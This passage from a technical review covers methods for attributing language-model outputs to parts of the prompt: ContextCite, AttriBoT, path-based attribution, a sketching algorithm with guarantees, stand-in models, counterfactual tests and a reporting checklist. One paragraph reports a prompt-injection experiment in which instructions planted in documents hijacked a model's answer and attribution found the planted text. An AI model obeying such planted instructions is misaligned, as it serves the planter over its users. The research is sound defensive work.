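Goldwasser and Hooker offer a test of whether the top-ranked feature's true importance exceeds that of every other feature. It uses the estimated importance values and their variances, and accounts for the feature having been selected because its estimate was the highest. If the top-ranked feature passes, the test moves to the next feature down, and it stops at the first failure. A user might learn, for example, that the top three ranks are reliable and the rest are not. It isn't valid to keep sampling until this test succeeds, because every extra check is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker provide a separate sequential version for users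 who want to sample that way.

### Which passage led to the answer?

People often give a language model documents and ask a question about them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call finding the parts of the prompt that led to an answer *context attribution*. This differs from asking for citations, because a passage can lead to a statement without supporting it, for instance when the model misreads it.

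Their method, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply mainly to sentences, is a relative of LIME:

1. Keep each sentence of the documents with a probability of one half and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer given the shortened prompt, and convert it to a logit, ln( p / (1 − p) ).
3. Repeat this for a few dozen random subsets, and fit a linear function that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

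The weights of the linear function are the attributions. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be typical for single statements in summaries and answers. A statement that depended on dozens of sentences would need more removals.

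With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient norms on three datasets and two open models. These tests measured how well the attributions predicted the effect of deleting sentences, which is what the method is fitted to do. Another experiment is more convincing because the cause was known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hijacked the model's answer by planting instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. Using random removals also assigns some importance to repeated evidence, which leave-one-out misses.

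### Making leave-one-out faster

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the target and speed it up. They define the importance of a passage as the drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability when the passage is missing, and combine several shortcuts:

- Caching reuses earlier work. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the tenth passage leaves the computation for the first nine unchanged. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast.
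- Grouping removes whole paragraphs first and examines single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the best two paragraphs takes 11 runs and then 21 shorter ones, instead of 101. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. It doesn't write the answer, but only computes how likely the large model's answer is with each passage missing.

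Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Scores from stand-ins with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated with the large model's scores at 0.94 and 0.88, respectively.

ContextCite and AttriBoT can both miss influence that passes through the model's own text. When a model reasons in steps, a passage may shape an early step that then shapes the conclusion. If the user explains only the conclusion and holds the earlier steps fixed, the passage gets little credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this by scoring the influence of every earlier token on every later one and multiplying the scores along each path. For example, if an intermediate step depends entirely on passage A, and the conclusion depends 80 percent on that step and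 20 percent on passage B, direct attribution gives A 0 and B 0.2, while the path method gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The path method improved several attribution methods, by up to 40 percent on average, but it requires setting negative influences to zero, so it can't show that a passage counted against the conclusion.

### A guarantee for long prompts

Neither ContextCite nor AttriBoT guarantees its accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gave an algorithm that does. It estimates all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, using on the order of

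√( ln(1/ε) ) / ε

calls. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm treats deletion as gradual by giving each passage i a weight wᵢ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), which makes the score a smooth function of the weights. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt predicts the score at wᵢ = 1. The algorithm computes the first-order terms exactly from the gradient and estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions. It then deletes the passages with the largest estimated errors, one at a time, to get their exact values.

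The guarantee assumes **stability**, which means that the terms of the expansion shrink quickly. If ‖Tᵣ‖ is the overall size of the coefficients of degree r, there must be a bound α(B) for every positive B such that

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for all r ≥ 1

The error is then at most ε × α(4). The assumption rules out models that hardly react until a passage is almost gone. For example, if the score is 1 − w²⁰, deleting the passage lowers it from 1 to 0, but the first 19 derivatives at w = 0 are all zero. For this function α(4) is at least 4²⁰, or about 10¹², so the guarantee is useless. An expansion around the full prompt fails here for the same reason the plain gradient does, which is saturation.

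Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages. After they set aside the passage that contained the answer, the coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured. This is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it for higher orders or other models. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that direct deletion may be faster for 12 passages. With the constants in their proof and an ε of 0.01, the exact deletions alone require about 3,000 calls, so the guarantee can save calls only on prompts with more than about 3,000 pieces.

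Each of these "calls" also returns gradients and higher derivatives, and fading a passage out means changing the model's attention scores. The algorithm is therefore useful to a model's developer, or to anyone with an open model, but not to an outsider who has only a text interface. ContextCite and AttriBoT also need more than text, because they use the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer.

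### Borrowing gradients from an open model

Someone without access to a closed model's gradients can run an open model on the same prompt and explain the open model instead. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, only once to get an answer. The open model Qwen-8B then computes how likely that answer is under altered prompts, and a linear fit to the results gives the attributions. Because Qwen-8B is open, its gradients could also be used.

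Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 quiz questions by hand. Their method, which uses a stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the labels better than a rival that queries GPT-4o-mini itself (F1 of 0.51 against 0.37). But the labels record what people consider important, so the comparison measures plausibility. GPT-4o-mini may have learned an answer in training and relied on other words, or on very few of them. Agreement was also modest by AUROC, at 0.56 for their method and 0.43 for the rival, where chance is 0.5.

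The gradient of a stand-in model describes the closed model only to the extent that both respond to the prompt in the same way, and the evidence on this is mixed. The correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 in AttriBoT come from models of the same family, trained on similar data. They were also measured on documents in which a few sentences hold the answer, and a few large values can dominate this kind of correlation. They show that a smaller model from the same family finds the decisive sentences, but provide little evidence about how well it ranks the others.

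*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compared word rankings from seven models, several of them unrelated. The rank correlation was −0.07 between GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and at most 0.44 for any pair. Sampling noise may partly explain these low correlations, since Rauba and colleagues found that such correlations fluctuate when they draw few answers. If repeated runs of each model correlated at only 0.5, even two models with identical true rankings would show a correlation of about 0.5. A comparison between models should therefore also report how well repeated runs of each model correlate.

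Sampling noise can't explain all the disagreement between models' feature rankings. In an experiment with 30 features, Caraker and colleagues found that random sampling made the order of importance unstable for 11 percent of feature pairs, and for only 4 percent with four times as many background samples. Across 20 separately trained networks, the order was unstable for 87 percent of pairs. More computing can therefore make a stand-in's ranking precise without bringing it closer to the closed model's ranking.

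A stand-in is more useful for choosing what to test. If its gradients single out five of 50 sentences, the user can delete each of those five in turn from the closed model's prompt and sample 800 answers for each version and for the original. This takes 4,800 calls, instead of 40,800 to test all 50 sentences. Liu and colleagues use a similar filter within one model family. The top ten passages from their 8-billion-parameter stand-in included 85 percent of the passages that stood out for the large model, so the other 15 percent would never have been tested. Also testing a few sentences that the stand-in ranked low gives the user some chance of noticing such a miss.

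### Asking one definite question

Many users don't need a ranking. A lawyer may want to know whether a model's advice depends on the client's name, and a doctor may want to know whether a recommendation would change if the patient were ten years older. Changing that detail in the input and querying the model again is safer than relying on many popular attribution methods, which can't guarantee a better answer to such questions than guessing.

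This also takes far fewer calls. One question involves two versions of the prompt, so detecting a change of 0.05 at two standard errors takes 1,600 calls. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes only 100 calls, 50 for each version.

Rauba and colleagues test whether a word in a prompt affects a model's free-text answers. They replace the word with a closely related one, sample many answers to the original and altered prompts, and convert each answer into an embedding so that answers with the same meaning count as similar. If answers to the altered prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ among themselves, the word has an effect. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, so their order could have been noise.

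Their software automatically picks neighbours with similar embeddings, and they acknowledge that reliable neighbours can be hard to find. A user with a specific question can write a better alteration. For example, to test whether advice on a contract depends on the governing law, one could change "California" to "New York" everywhere it occurs, so the contract stays consistent and realistic. A changed answer shows that the model's output depends on that fact in that contract. To rule out a reaction to the wording, one can repeat the test with paraphrases that keep the fact unchanged.

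An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. With 50 answers per version, a change of 0.05 would usually go unnoticed, and the model might still respond to a different alteration, such as a move to another country. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because a written justification doesn't isolate the inputs that influenced the output.

### What a perturbation report should state

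Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, on the grounds that no method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Without knowing how someone produced a ranking, a reader can't tell whether a different ranking contradicts it or answers another question. For perturbation methods, the report should include at least:

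- the score, such as the log-probability of a fixed answer or the share of sampled answers that recommend surgery, together with the model version and temperature;
- the replacement, including whether deleted text leaves a gap, a placeholder or nothing;
- the grouping of the input into words, sentences or passages, and whether the user chose it before seeing any results;
- the number of altered inputs and, with text-only access, the number of answers for each;
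- the spread of the values and ranks over repeated runs. In a test on 120 cases, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that sorting numerical features into five or more bins changed LIME's scores no more than simply running LIME again did, so a comparison of two single runs could not have separated the effect from noise;
- the results under a second replacement. Someone who deleted sentences could swap them for neutral sentences of similar length, and someone with full probabilities could average over the likely alternatives to a token, as Shilpika and colleagues do. If a feature ranks high under only one replacement, the report should say so next to the ranking.
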